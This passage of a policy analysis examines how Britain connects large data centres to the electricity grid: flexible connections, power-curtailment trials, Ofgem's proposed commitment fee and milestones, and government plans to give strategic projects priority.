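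With a flexible or "non-firm" connection, the company connects the site early but can, under the contract, hold it to 60 MW when the substation is close to its limit. When that happens, the control room sends a signal with a target, a start time and a duration. The data centre operator then slows or pauses computing jobs, moves them to another site, or switches part of the load to batteries or generators. When the new equipment is ready, the 60 MW restriction can end and the connection becomes firm.

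The developer gives up some computing to start earning income several years earlier, which seems worthwhile if the grid is under stress for only a few hours. The arrangement is much less attractive to a lender if nobody can predict the number of those hours.

### Trials of cutting power on request

The main British evidence comes from five days in December 2025 at a London data centre run by the cloud company Nebius. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes how National Grid and EPRI, an American power industry research institute, sent 22 instructions containing more than 200 separate power targets to a cluster of 96 NVIDIA chips drawing 130 kW. Software from the company Emerald AI selected which jobs to slow down or postpone, without advance information about which jobs would start or finish.

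The organisers based the tests on real events, including the surge in demand when television viewers put their kettles on during a football match and the sudden loss of generation after a lightning strike in 2019. They gave no warning of the lightning-strike test, and the cluster cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds. In further tests it cut its power by 40% in about a minute, and held cuts of 10% to 40% for two to ten hours. It met every target, and the most important jobs kept running at nearly full speed.

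This is good evidence that the method works on a small scale. The cluster was about 1/1,800 the size of the average project in Ofgem's July list, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a large site would also have to coordinate its cooling and electrical systems. The jobs in London were training, fine-tuning and batch processing, all of which can be delayed. A bank's payment system or a busy chatbot can tolerate much less delay. The results cover power and computing speed but not the financial effects, and expensive chips bring in less revenue when they run slowly.

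Everyone who wrote the paper works for Emerald AI or its partners in the trials, and National Grid's investment arm owns a stake in Emerald AI. Nobody involved had a reason to look hard for a workload that would fail, though this doesn't make the measurements wrong.

National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* also says that data centres could release more than 2 GW back to the grid when needed, out of over 6 GW expected by 2030. This is roughly the trial's one-third cut applied to the whole 6 GW, but a site can only release power it is drawing. If the sites drew 44% of their capacity, as NESO's 2025 forecast implies for an average hour, a one-third cut would release about 0.9 GW, and less if many of them ran work that can't be interrupted.

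American trials have given similar results. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (2025) reports that the same software cut the power of a 256-chip cluster in Phoenix, Arizona, by 25% for three hours. Williams and colleagues also moved work between two 60 kW clusters in Virginia and Illinois. When they limited power in Virginia for three hours, requests shifted to Illinois, and users of the Virginia cluster would have waited about 30 milliseconds longer for a reply to begin. A testing tool generated the requests, although their paper's introduction calls the traffic "live".

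Contracts are now becoming large enough to be useful. The research review *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) cites Google's March 2026 announcement of agreements with five American utilities covering 1 GW of demand reductions on request. NVIDIA's planned site of nearly 100 MW in Virginia will use the London trial as its model and should be a far better test of whether the method works at scale.

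### How much flexible load Britain could take

The case for flexible connections is that a grid built for its busiest hour has spare capacity in most others. Ofgem and NESO are studying how often they might have to restrict data centres. Ofgem's *Connect Update* (2026) warns that the answer will be a range because it depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

NESO's Triad records for the winter of 2025/26 give a rough estimate of how long new data centres would have to cut their demand. This assumes that the system can always meet the highest demand in those records, 45.0 GW on 5 January, and that the data centres draw a constant 6.3 GW unless told to cut. The system could just have supplied them on 11 February, when demand peaked at 38.7 GW, but thirty-odd days had higher peaks. If the data centres had to cut for three hours on each of those days, the total would be around 100 hours, or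 a little over 1% of the year.

The depth of the cuts is a bigger problem than the number of hours. On 3 February, when demand peaked at 41.2 GW, the data centres would have had to shed 2.5 GW, or 40% of their load, the same share as the London cluster managed. On 6 and 7 January, with demand above 43 GW, they would have had to shed more than two thirds of their load, and on 5 January all of it. Software could make the cuts needed on many of the evenings, but on the coldest ones the sites would need batteries or generators.

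The calculation is generous in some ways, because it ignores local limits like those in West London and treats power stations as equally available all winter, although NESO found supply tightest in March. However, 6.3 GW is a load rather than a contracted capacity. If data centres use 44% of their contracted capacity, it corresponds to about 14 GW of contracts. That is far more than NESO expects developers to build by 2036, but less than a third of the queue Ofgem described in February.

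### Ofgem's Connect proposals

On 16 June 2026 Ofgem set out how it might use these ideas under Connect, the third part of its reform. The proposals cover who builds the wires and how a large site behaves once it is connected.

A developer can build its own high-voltage connection and hand it over to the transmission owner only in limited cases, for example when the site is within 2 km of the existing network and nobody else could share the equipment. Ofgem wants to allow this in more cases, and has decided to use new legal powers to change the industry's rules instead of waiting for the industry to amend them. In Ireland, where developers have had this option for over 20 years, most customers use it, and case studies found that some projects were about 20% cheaper and 11 months faster. Those projects were selected for study and may not be typical. Ofgem also notes that building the connection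 privately helps little if the existing network has no spare capacity.

Other developers want to keep the equipment they build. Anyone who owns high-voltage assets currently needs either a transmission licence, which was designed for companies with large networks, or an individual exemption from the government. Ofgem is prioritising a simpler licence for an "independent transmission owner". The government may also exempt some classes of project. Ofgem is working with National Grid and NESO to let customers in England and Wales request a high-voltage connection, as customers in Scotland already can.

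For sites in operation, Ofgem is considering several kinds of agreement. In a phased or "ramped" connection, the site's permitted power rises over a number of years. This suits data centres, which usually fill up slowly, and lets a site open while work on the wider network continues. Ofgem may also make developers disclose how fast they expect to grow and how much of their capacity they will use, which would have helped with nearly every estimate of the queue so far. Another idea is an "N-1 connection", a non-firm type that departs from the usual planning standard. (In engineers' shorthand, N-1 is a network with one component out of action.)

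Ofgem thinks existing regulation allows network companies to tailor their offers. The companies told Ofgem they are reluctant to do so because they have too many enquiries and worry about appearing to discriminate between customers. If that is the obstacle, a clearer set of standard agreements could help quite quickly.

The most contentious proposal, which Ofgem is exploring, is a backstop that would let NESO order data centres to cut their load in an emergency, whatever their contract. Developers object that this would make projects harder to finance. Ofgem replies that grid operators could connect more data centres sooner if they had a reliable last resort, and that they would need it less if more sites offered flexibility voluntarily. Ofgem's argument seems right in principle, but lenders will want to know how many hours a year a data centre would likely have to cut its load, and Ofgem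 had no figure to give in June.

New technical codes are at an earlier stage. An expert group convened by NESO is working out what data centres should have to do to keep the system stable. After what happened in Virginia, an obvious candidate is a rule requiring them to stay connected through brief voltage dips. Such a rule is much easier to impose before the sites are built. Ofgem planned to consult on most of the Connect measures in autumn 2026, before a new application window that it expected late in the year.

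### The turn to gas

Ofgem reported in June that applications to join the gas network were rising, mainly because developers wanted to start operating data centres before their electricity connections were ready. The gas networks' data suggested around 117 active cases, mostly at distribution level, ranging from first enquiries to formal applications. It isn't clear that every case is a data centre. Buro Happold found that the gas distributor Cadent has had more interest from data centres in London since early 2025 than in all previous years combined.

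Data centres are seeking gas connections mainly for speed. A connection typically takes six months to two years, according to the gas networks' trade body, cited in *Pipe dream* (Anthony, GridteamAI, 2026). The trade body also said in April that seven data centre applications had secured connections, for a total of 15.4 TWh of gas, apparently per year. Anthony calculates that this would generate about 6 to 8 TWh of electricity at an efficiency of 40–50%. That is more than NESO expects all of Britain's data centres to use in 2026.

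Burning 15.4 TWh of gas releases roughly 2.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, at the usual factor of about 0.18 kg per kilowatt-hour. Not all of this would be additional, because gas power stations would supply some of the same sites' electricity if they drew from the grid, especially on still winter evenings. But grid electricity is much cleaner on windy days, and a site without a connection can't use it.

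The government's target for 2030 limits gas plants without carbon capture to less than 5% of Great Britain's generation in a typical year. One of NESO's two pathways to the target includes 18.1 TWh from such plants. The seven connections could produce gas power equal to between a third and just over two fifths of that amount. This is an upper limit, since some connections may be only for backup and others may never be used.

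The type of engine determines whether the power would count against the target. The government's method includes electricity that businesses generate for themselves, so power from a plain gas engine at a data centre counts. It leaves out most combined heat and power plants, which also use the engine's waste heat, on the grounds that electricity is not their main purpose. Anthony at GridteamAI points out that the technical document behind this definition does not mention data centres. A developer that used its engines' waste heat might therefore fall outside the target while burning about as much gas.

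Developers usually describe gas power as a temporary supply until the grid connection arrives. In London, where the wait is 7 to 13 years, they could need it for much of an engine's working life.

### Household bills

New data centres can raise or lower household bills. Much of a network's cost is fixed, so each customer's share can fall as more customers join. For example, a hypothetical network that costs £500 million a year and delivers 50 TWh would cost its customers 1p per kilowatt-hour, or £27 a year for a household using 2,700 kilowatt-hours. If data centres add 5 TWh and need no new equipment, the household's share falls to about £24.50. If they need equipment costing £50 million a year, the share stays at £27, and at £100 million a year it rises to about £29.50.

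Steve Smith, who runs National Grid's investment arm, said after the London trial that flexible data centres could connect without major new network capacity and "help to lower network charges for customers over time". This is plausible where the network has room outside peak hours, but the trial did not measure any effect on charges, and National Grid gains from connecting new customers.

West London looks more like the expensive case, with a large new substation built mainly for data centres and a new line to follow. Who pays depends on the charging rules. A data centre that pays for the capacity it reserves bears the cost of any it leaves idle, whereas one that pays for the energy it uses leaves more of the cost to everyone else if it runs at a third of its capacity. For connections that developers build themselves and then hand over, Ofgem says that, at a minimum, other consumers should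 pay nothing extra because of a developer's choice to build. It has not yet settled how to charge for those assets.

Flexibility can also shift costs without reducing them. A data centre that cut its load by 40% in each of the three Triad half-hours would cut its Triad-based transmission charges by 40%. Everybody gains if this lets National Grid build less, but if it has already built the line, other customers have to make up the difference. A data centre that runs on gas and never joins the electricity grid contributes nothing to the network's fixed costs.

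## Financial modelling of the proposed commitment fee

In July 2026 Ofgem proposed that anyone holding a grid connection for a large data centre should guarantee between £237,500 and £712,500 for every megawatt. Developers would get the guarantee back if they finished the project and lose it if they gave up. Ofgem wants a sum high enough to drive out speculative projects but low enough for developers who intend to build to afford. Judging by its figures, the lower end of the range would already deter anyone with little prospect of selling a site, while the upper end could take a third of the value of a genuine project that has to wait until 2035.

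### How the guarantee works

The "data centre commitment fee" would cover projects of 40 MW or more, from the day the developer accepts a connection offer until energisation. The developer would have to back the full amount from the start with cash, a letter of credit or a performance bond (a promise by a bank or a creditworthy company to pay). It would owe the whole fee if it withdrew or switched the site to another use, part of it if it reduced the capacity it had asked for, and nothing otherwise. Ofgem would pass forfeited money to consumers through lower transmission charges.

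The 40 MW threshold covers 99% of the capacity in the data centre queue. Projects on the regional networks count only if they need a study of their effect on the transmission network, but Ofgem found just five above 40 MW that don't need one.

Ofgem intends the fee to apply to the existing queue as well as to new applicants. Developers that have signed an offer under the reformed process would have three months after the fee takes effect to provide the guarantee, and those with an unsigned offer would have two. Sites due to connect within six months would be exempt. Anyone who leaves before the fee takes effect would owe nothing, so withdrawals should peak just before that date.

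Ofgem also asked whether developers that leave because of the fee should recover their other cancellation charges. A refund would encourage more of them to leave. But consumers might then have to pay for network works that had already begun, and weak projects might wait in the queue for a future increase in the fee so that they could leave for free.

The formula has three parts:

**fee = capacity in MW × average capital cost per MW × percentage**

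Ofgem puts the average cost of a data centre at £9.5 million per megawatt and the commitment fee at between 2.5% and 7.5% of that cost. A 100 MW data centre would cost £950 million, so its developer would have to guarantee between £23.75 million and £71.25 million. For the average project in the July queue, at 232 MW, the range is £55 million to £165 million. If every developer in the 73 GW queue stayed, their guarantees would total £17 billion to £52 billion, in addition to the securities they already provide for network works.

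### How Ofgem arrived at £9.5 million

The cost data come from the information requests that NESO and the distribution operators sent to developers in March 2026. Ofgem published average costs for 200 projects, grouped by size, in millions of pounds per megawatt.

| Size of project | Transmission: projects | Mean | Median | Distribution: projects | Mean | Median |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
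| Up to 10 MW | – | – | – | 7 | 27.0 | 9.5 |
| 10–50 MW | 1 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 8 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| 50–100 MW | 19 | 12.6 | 8.8 | 13 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| 100–500 MW | 111 | 10.3 | 8.6 | 22 | 6.9 | 7.7 |
| 500 MW and over | 19 | 7.5 | 5.9 | – | – | – |

Ofgem says it removed outliers and left out small projects, but it does not show the calculation. The mean is about £10.4 million for all 200 projects and £9.6 million without those below 50 MW, so Ofgem's figure looks like a fair average of what developers reported.

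The £9.5 million figure is less representative of a typical large project. The median is below that in every band from 50 MW upwards, and is only £5.9 million for the largest sites. A developer building at £5.9 million would have to guarantee between 4% and 12% of its actual budget, rather than 2.5% to 7.5%. This affects a large part of the queue, because sites of 500 MW or more hold 43% of its capacity.

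Ofgem considered charging different rates for projects of different sizes but decided against it. Developers might split a project to get a lower rate, and 19 projects are not much evidence for setting rates by size. Ofgem also rejected basing the fee on each developer's own cost estimate, which would give developers a reason to understate their costs. A flat charge per megawatt seems sensible for a fee on holding grid capacity, since a cheap data centre ties up as much of the grid as an expensive one with the same capacity.

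The percentage is a judgement because Ofgem has no figure for the harm speculative projects cause or for the value of scarce grid capacity. An auction might show what the capacity is worth, but Ofgem considered auctions outside the scope of this work. It compares the range with roughly three to nine months of the minimum return that investors expect.

### Why Ofgem chose a single lump sum

In February Ofgem had put forward four designs:

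- **Option 1A**: a deposit that the developer gets back all at once.
- **Option 1B**: a deposit that the developer gets back in stages as the project advances.
- **Option 2**: a deposit that starts smaller and grows over time.
- **Option 3**: a charge that the developer pays at the start and never gets back.

Ofgem dropped Option 3 in June because a developer that has already lost its money has little reason to hurry or to leave. In July it scored the remaining options from zero to five on four objectives and chose a version of Option 1A. The table adds a total that excludes the last objective, and the number of respondents to the February paper who favoured each option, though some favoured more than one.

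| | Option 1A | Option 1B | Option 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Discourages weak projects | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Encourages early withdrawal | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Encourages timely progress | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Simple to introduce and run | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| **Ofgem's total** | **16** | **13** | **14** |
| Total without simplicity | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Respondents in favour | 18 | 31 | 36 |
| Data centre developers in favour | 6 | 13 | 15 |

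Without the simplicity score, all three options tie at 11. Simplicity was not among the three objectives in the February paper, and Ofgem added it after reading the responses. It is a reasonable criterion, because under Option 1B NESO would have to recalculate a developer's guarantee every time a project passed a milestone, for hundreds of projects. But on Ofgem's scoring, a lump sum is easier to administer and no better overall at improving the queue. The scores are also rough judgements with equal weights, and Ofgem says they informed its choice but did not determine it.

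Of 120 respondents, 76 supported a fee of some kind and 14 opposed it. The supporters included 28 of the 40 respondents Ofgem identified as data centre developers. Those who preferred Option 2 argued that each increase would make a developer reconsider whether to continue. Critics of Option 1A feared that a rich but slow-moving company could provide the deposit once and then stay in the queue for years. Supporters of Option 1A liked its single refund point, which leaves less room for gaming. Developers also had a financial interest in the choice, because Options 1B and 2 would put less of their money at risk for much of the project.

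Option 2 is modelled on the rising fee that the regulator has already approved for power stations and batteries. Ofgem (2025) explained in December that this fee would give less viable projects the greatest incentive to leave early. In July, Option 2 got full marks for providing that incentive, but ranked below a lump sum overall.

Once a developer has provided a lump sum, it has a reason not to withdraw a failing project. Suppose a project's prospects collapse two years after its developer signed. If the developer withdraws, it loses the whole fee at once, whereas waiting costs only the upkeep of the guarantee and leaves some chance of a rescue. If the fee were instead due to increase next month, the developer would have a reason to leave now. Ofgem therefore needs another way to remove failed projects whose developers won't admit failure, and the milestones are largely meant to do this.

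### The effect on a genuine developer's returns

Ofgem tested the range on a hypothetical 100 MW data centre that takes two years to build and costs £9.5 million per megawatt. It earns rent of £125 per kilowatt a month and has running costs of £15 on the same basis. (The consultation gives the unit as "kwh", but the results only make sense per kilowatt.) Its annual rent is £150 million, less £18 million in running costs and £9.5 million for maintenance. Ofgem assumed 2% inflation, projected ten years of cash flow, and added a value for the years after that.

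It chose the rent and costs so that the project would return about 15% a year before the fee, tax or borrowing. It assumed the developer deposits the fee in cash at the end of 2026 and gets it back on connection. The table gives the project's internal rate of return (its average annual return) and net present value (what its future profits are worth today, allowing for investors' required return of 10.95%).

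| Year of connection | Value: no fee | 2.5% fee | 7.5% fee | Return: no fee | 2.5% fee | 7.5% fee |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2029 | £210m | £205m | £192m | 14.7% | 14.5% | 14.2% |
| 2032 | £163m | £153m | £131m | 14.7% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| 2035 | £127m | £113m | £84m | 14.7% | 14.0% | 13.0% |

In the worst case, a 7.5% fee on a 2035 connection, the rate of return falls from 14.7% to 13.0%. Ofgem concluded that its range of fees "would not materially impact viable projects". But the same fee reduces the project's value by about a third, from £127 million to £84 million. For a 2029 connection, a 7.5% fee reduces the value by 9% and a 2.5% fee reduces it by 2%.

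The developer loses money because its deposit earns no interest. At a 10.95% discount rate, a £71.25 million deposit refunded after nine years is worth only about £28 million today, a loss of about £43 million. Ofgem's hypothetical project would still be profitable, because its 13.0% return is above the required return. A project with the same connection date that was worth less than £43 million before the fee would no longer be worth building.

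Ofgem points out that a cash deposit is the most expensive way to provide the guarantee. If a bank instead charged 2% a year for a letter of credit, the cost would be about £1.4 million a year, or £8 million in today's money over nine years, and the project's value would fall by only 6%. Large companies could probably get terms like these. A bank might ask a small developer to deposit most of the cash anyway, which would bring the developer's costs close to Ofgem's worst case.

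Ofgem also argues that genuine developers would gain if the fee cleared the queue and let them connect sooner. In its table, a project that connects in 2032 and provides the highest fee is worth £131 million, slightly more than one that connects in 2035 and provides none, so connecting three years earlier would offset the highest fee. But Ofgem does not estimate how many projects would connect sooner, or by how much, and a developer has to provide the guarantee before it knows whether its connection date will improve.

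The model does not account for the risk that a project fails. A developer that accepts an offer for 2035 may still be refused planning permission or fail to find a customer. At the top of the range, it would risk £71.25 million for a project worth £127 million if all goes well. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard also notes that the fee could apply before a developer has secured all its land and planning rights, and well before a final investment decision. For a company with several uncertain sites, the chance of losing the money may matter more than the cost of setting it aside.

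### The effect on someone who wants to sell

Ofgem did not model the other side, the developer that holds a place in the hope of selling it. The following illustration uses an invented probability. Suppose someone holds a 100 MW connection and has a 10% chance of selling the site to a company that will build on it and take over the guarantee. Otherwise the holder forfeits the minimum fee of £23.75 million. To break even, a tenth of the gain from a sale has to cover nine tenths of the fee:

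**0.1 × gain = 0.9 × £23.75 million, so gain = £213.75 million**

The holder therefore needs to expect a gain of more than about £214 million. No sensible buyer would pay that much, because it exceeds the value of the finished data centre in Ofgem's model, even with a connection in 2029. A land developer that holds ten such sites, sells one and abandons nine would need the same gain, so the fee, had it been in force, would have made that strategy unviable.

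The fee is less decisive for holders with better odds. If a sale would bring in £50 million, the holder needs a 32% chance of success to break even with a 2.5% fee, and a 59% chance with a 7.5% fee. Raising the fee from the bottom of the range to the top therefore mainly drives out projects with a moderate chance of success, some of which are worth keeping. It has little further effect on projects with almost no chance, which would leave even at the lower fee. On these numbers, the case for the lower end of the range is considerably stronger.

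The modelling results depend heavily on the value of a place in the queue, which is unknown, and some developers may overestimate their chances. However, neither problem changes the result for a developer with ten sites and no customers.

Ofgem expects the fee to push such holders to sell earlier to companies that can provide the guarantee, or to build the projects themselves. It also expects developers with several genuine sites to keep only as many as they can afford to build. It hopes some will ask for less capacity, which they would have to do before the fee took effect, because they would forfeit part of the fee if they reduced their capacity later.

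In its August briefing, Slaughter and May expects the fee and the milestones together to amount to an "outright cull". The trade association techUK would welcome a cull, having long argued that most of the queued data centres will never be energised and must be removed from the queue. In ITPro's *Ofgem mulls fees for data center grid connection requests*, Mark Pestridge of the operator Telehouse Europe said that a refundable fee should not deter serious investors, but that the grid would still lack capacity. Electrical Review's *Ofgem targets speculative data centre projects holding grid capacity* notes that the capacity a departing project frees may be of no use to the next developer, which could still need a new substation elsewhere.

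### The milestones and the penalty for missing them

Developers already have to meet deadlines, known as M1 to M8, for planning, design and construction. Ofgem would add new tests for data centres with at least 10 MW of computing load. It set this threshold below the fee's 40 MW so that a developer could not avoid both measures by applying for 39 MW. In the table, the deadlines for the two tests closest to connection depend on how far away the connection date is.

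| New milestone | What the developer must show | Connection in 2–3 years | Connection in 5 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0.5.Dc | A non-binding agreement with an end user, or a plan to run the site itself | 6 months after signing | 6 months after signing |
| M2.Dc | Orders for transformers, switchgear or similar equipment | 12 months before connection | 30 months before connection |
| M6.Dc | Finance, a certified technical design and, if the site is for lease or sale, a binding customer contract | 9 months before connection | 18 months before connection |

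Developers would choose between two routes, one for companies that will run the data centre and one for those that will lease or sell it, and could switch once. Ofgem prefers that the binding contract cover at least 20% of the site's computing capacity for at least a year. It also considered requiring 50%, which would be hard for operators with many small customers, and accepting any amount, which would prove very little.

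A developer could show that it has finance with an investment-grade credit rating, either its own or that of a parent company that has legally committed to support it. Without a rating, it could provide enforceable credit support such as a letter of credit. For the technical test, an independent body would have to certify the design against one of three recognised data centre standards.

A developer that misses a deadline or submits misleading evidence could lose both its place in the queue and its commitment fee. For a 100 MW site, failing to find a customer in time could cost between £23.75 million and £71.25 million. Developers already in the queue would get six extra months for each applicable deadline if they have signed a reformed offer, and would be exempt if they are about to connect or are already past M6.

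The tests are strict, but most of them come late. A developer that signs in January 2027 for a connection at the end of 2035 would need a non-binding agreement by July 2027, but under the existing rules would not have to start on planning permission until the end of 2031. It would have to order equipment by mid-2033 and sign a binding customer contract by mid-2034. A data centre that takes two years to build would have to be under construction by the end of 2033 to open on time. The customer contract would therefore be due about six months after a serious developer had started building, too late to free the capacity quickly for anyone else.

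For the years in between, Ofgem is relying on the fee and that early agreement. A non-binding agreement eight years before opening may be hard for an honest developer to get, and fairly easy for a less scrupulous one to arrange with a friendly company. NESO or the distribution operator would have to judge whether it was genuine. Ofgem found that 86 of the 120 responses to the February paper favoured stronger readiness tests, but several warned about asking for customers too early. Customers want a firm connection date before they sign, but a developer could need a signed customer to get that date.

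### Frontier's case for planning permission and a rising fee

Frontier Economics objects to the timing of the fee. In its example, the developer of a 500 MW project seven years from connection would have to guarantee roughly £120 million to £360 million as soon as it accepted the offer. Large technology companies tend to secure space two or three years ahead, so the developer may not be able to sign a customer for another four or five years. A developer with suitable land, a workable connection and likely demand might still be unable to raise that much credit so early.

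Ofgem, by contrast, argues that investors should be willing to back a sound project, so a developer's failure to provide the guarantee suggests that investors doubt the project will ever open. Frontier replies that a viable project can still be hard to finance at an early stage. It fears that the fee would favour companies with large balance sheets, and that specialists who assemble land and obtain permissions would leave the market. Technology companies would then have fewer British sites to choose from and might build in other countries.

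Ofgem's modelling does not address this objection because it assumes the developer has already raised the money. The objection is strongest for connections in the 2030s, where the modelled cost is highest. However, some of those specialists are the land bankers that Ofgem hopes to remove, and a specialist that can persuade a larger partner to share the risk could stay.

Frontier would ask developers for outline planning permission (approval in principle, with the details to follow) before giving them a firm place in the queue. It would also ask for a modest guarantee that rises as connection approaches, much like Option 2. It would want a good reason for each further test of whether a developer has customers or equipment orders. Developers could still tell the networks about likely demand before they had permission, so planning for new lines would not have to wait.

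Ofgem found that 53 respondents favoured some kind of planning test. Of these, 21 preferred outline permission and only four preferred full permission. Supporters of outline permission said getting it takes enough time and money to show a developer is serious, without fixing a design that the eventual customer may want to change.

Ofgem nevertheless decided against using planning permission as an entry test. According to Frontier, Ofgem was concerned that local planning authorities differ and that a permission could lapse long before the site connects. Respondents had given typical limits of three years for full permission and five for outline, so a site connecting in 2035 might need to renew permission granted in 2027. Frontier argues that all the authorities work within one national framework, and that having to renew or build on a permission would be a useful check that the developer was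 still making progress.

Ofgem's worry about expiry seems manageable, since the existing milestones already require planning permission later on. But planning permission and a fee filter out different projects. A planning test removes sites where building won't be allowed, but it does much less to stop a developer that obtains permission for ten sites and intends to sell one, because permission makes every site more valuable. A guarantee is good at deterring that developer but doesn't test whether the site is suitable. Frontier's combination of the two is therefore more convincing than planning permission alone, provided that the early guarantee is large enough to deter such developers.

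Frontier also called for a fuller impact assessment, covering competition and the kinds of project that would come forward. This would be worth having before Ofgem chose a fee near the top of its range. The July consultation contains no estimate of how many gigawatts would leave the queue at 2.5% or 7.5%, or how many of those would otherwise have been built.

### Fees in Spain, Texas and Georgia

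The British fee would be several times higher than the foreign fees Ofgem considered. The table converts the foreign fees at $1.30 and €1.15 to the pound.

| Place | Fee per MW | In pounds | British minimum compared with this | British maximum compared with this |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Spain | €40,000 | about £35,000 | 7 times | 20 times |
| Texas | $50,000 | about £38,000 | 6 times | 19 times |
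| Georgia, US | $70,000 | about £54,000 | 4 times | 13 times |

Ofgem calls these "relevant but imperfect comparators". The law firm WFW also describes the Spanish scheme as similar to the British proposal. Ofgem understands that Spain's fee has had only a limited effect on the data centre queue there, and the two American fees are too new to judge. The rules also differ on whether developers get the money back and what other guarantees they must provide.

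Spain's experience is some evidence that a fee of £35,000 per megawatt is too low. At that level, the holder with a 10% chance of selling a 100 MW site would break even on a gain of about £31 million, which a buyer might well pay for a site with power. But Spain's experience cannot show whether the right fee is £100,000 or £700,000 per megawatt. None of the three places has tried a fee as high as Ofgem's minimum, so Britain would be the first to test whether one works and what else it deters.

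### Whether Ofgem has decided

The consultation closed on 16 September 2026. Ofgem had said it would settle on the fee's value in the autumn and take its decisions later in the year, but no decision had emerged by 7 December, the date of the new queue analysis that Campbell reported. In late November, Anthony at GridteamAI still described the fee as proposed. Green reported that Ofgem was minded to approve a financial commitment in September, but this is a separate one for batteries.

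Once it decides, Ofgem could move fairly fast. The Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025 gives it temporary powers to change licences, industry codes and existing connection agreements directly, and Ofgem published draft legal text with the consultation. If the fee took effect on the last day of 2026, developers with signed offers would have until the end of March 2027 to provide the guarantee. Ofgem also wants NESO to be able to revise the fee's value later, with Ofgem's approval. Developers that did not accept an increase would have three months to leave without paying the fee.

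## Government plans and testimony on which projects come first

If the commitment fee drives developers out of the queue, the capacity they give up would generally go to the next suitable project under the present rules. The government wants NESO and the network companies to offer this capacity first to projects that ministers consider strategically important, and to reserve future capacity for such projects too. It has drafted many of the rules, but when it restated the plan in October 2026 it had still not defined what counts as a strategic data centre.

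### The powers in the 2025 Act

The electricity industry normally writes its own connection rules. Companies propose changes to the industry codes, and Ofgem approves or rejects them but can rarely propose one itself. A substantial reform can take years. The Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025, which became law on 18 December 2025, offers a faster route. In its consultation of 11 March 2026, the UK Government explained how it intended to use three sections of the Act:

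- **Section 14** lets the energy secretary or Ofgem rewrite licences, codes and the methods NESO uses to order the queue. This power is temporary.
- **Section 17**, also temporary, lets them direct NESO or a network company to change individual customers' connection agreements.
- **Section 18** lets the energy secretary designate a published plan as strategic. NESO and the network companies must then "have regard to" the plan when they manage connections. This power is permanent.

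Ministers and Ofgem may use the temporary powers only to improve the process for managing connections, but that can include changing the order in which projects connect. A duty to have regard to a plan is fairly weak, since a company can consider the plan and still decide not to follow it. The government proposed a firmer obligation under section 14, which it would use to write priority for strategic projects into NESO's rules.

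### How a project would become strategic

The government would publish a list of strategic projects in a designated plan. The energy secretary would then direct NESO to treat them as "designated", a status NESO can already give to projects such as those critical to security of supply.

When NESO designates a project itself, it has to consult the public for at least 28 days and send its decision to Ofgem, which can reject it. The draft licence text exempts the government's choices from both steps. Ministers would still have to identify each project and explain how it fits a designated plan.

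The consultation comes closest to defining "strategic" in its scoring system for the Connections Accelerator Service, through which officials help important projects seek earlier connections. A government department or mayoral authority has to sponsor each project. Officials then score it from 1 to 4 on economic criteria (capital investment, long-term jobs and fit with the government's Industrial Strategy) or on social ones. They can add a "boost" for national security or exceptional circumstances.

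The economic criteria should suit data centres, which are very expensive to build. The criteria do not include emissions or the cost of reinforcing the grid. Sponsors are responsible for checking the figures they submit, although they want their projects to succeed.

### Who would gain capacity and who would wait

The government gave four hypothetical worked examples. The last column of the table is partly inferred, because the government said much less about the projects that would lose out.

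| Strategic project | Under present rules | With priority | Effect on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 MW AI data centre | Half connects in 2031, half in 2033 | All connects in 2029 | A 100 MW data centre keeps its 2031 date but misses the chance to move up |
| 50 MW port | 2040 | 2036 | The next project in line misses capacity that a data centre has released |
| 100 MW green steel plant | 2038 | 2033 | Another project in the same batch probably slips to 2038 |
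| 500 MW AI Growth Zone | No place until a developer has land | 2034 | Later applicants queue behind a reserved place |

In the first two examples, a project leaves the queue and NESO reallocates its capacity. No other project's connection date gets later, though some developers miss out on an earlier date they would otherwise have had. The departing project frees 200 MW and the other data centre needs only 100 MW, but the government does not explain why, under present rules, the AI data centre could not use some of the released capacity in 2029.

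The steel plant is a harder case. It is fifth in a batch of seven applications, and the local network can connect only the first three before it needs works that will finish in 2038. Giving the plant priority would move it to first place and push the third project to fourth, where it would presumably have to wait five more years. The government acknowledged that delays to other projects could have a cost, but did not estimate it.

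For the AI Growth Zone, NESO would reserve 500 MW before the developer had land or had applied for a connection. The network company could start building, and NESO would provide the financial security until the developer took over. This would avoid years of delay at a site the government is confident about. But if the developer never came, consumers could pay for works nobody needed, which is the risk Ofgem wants data centre developers to guarantee against.

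Even with priority, a project might not get an earlier connection date if no suitable capacity came free nearby or the network company could not build the connection in time.

The government was also considering a more far-reaching change, aligning data centre connections with regional targets in a future data centre strategy. Data centres would then face a test of need similar to the one that power stations and batteries already face. Projects that did not fit the targets could lose priority, although the government said it would consider protecting viable ones at an advanced stage. It planned to introduce the fee and the priority rules before the first application window after the queue reopens, and the alignment with regional targets at the second.

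The consultation closed on 15 April, and the government expected to summarise the responses within 12 weeks, by 8 July. By October it was promising to reserve and reallocate connections, and presenting this as settled policy.

### AI Growth Zones

The government has chosen five AI Growth Zones across England, Scotland and Wales, where it tries to remove obstacles to building large AI data centres. The main obstacle is electricity, and a developer in a zone needs a connection agreement like anyone else.

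In a November 2025 policy paper, the UK government promised to create ways to reserve and reallocate grid capacity for the zones and other strategic projects. It also promised to help developers in the zones build their own high-voltage equipment, and to support every zone through the Connections Accelerator Service. The March consultation proposed adding the zones to the list of strategic projects.

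The zones therefore depend on other developers leaving the queue. The government expects reallocating capacity to be the best way to speed up connections before 2030, since new lines take too long to build. If few projects near a zone withdraw, its priority will do little to speed up its connection in the short term.

### The Data Centre Covenant

The government offered a broader deal in HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), which it published with the Budget on 28 October. Woollacott (2026), in *Data Centre Covenant*, quotes the document's summary of the deal, which promises faster and more certain delivery "in return for responsible development". The government encourages all data centres to meet the document's five tests and requires strategic ones to do so if they want extra help.

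1. **Bills.** Data centres should cover any energy costs they create, make "credible commitments" for the grid capacity they request, and support clean power and security of supply.
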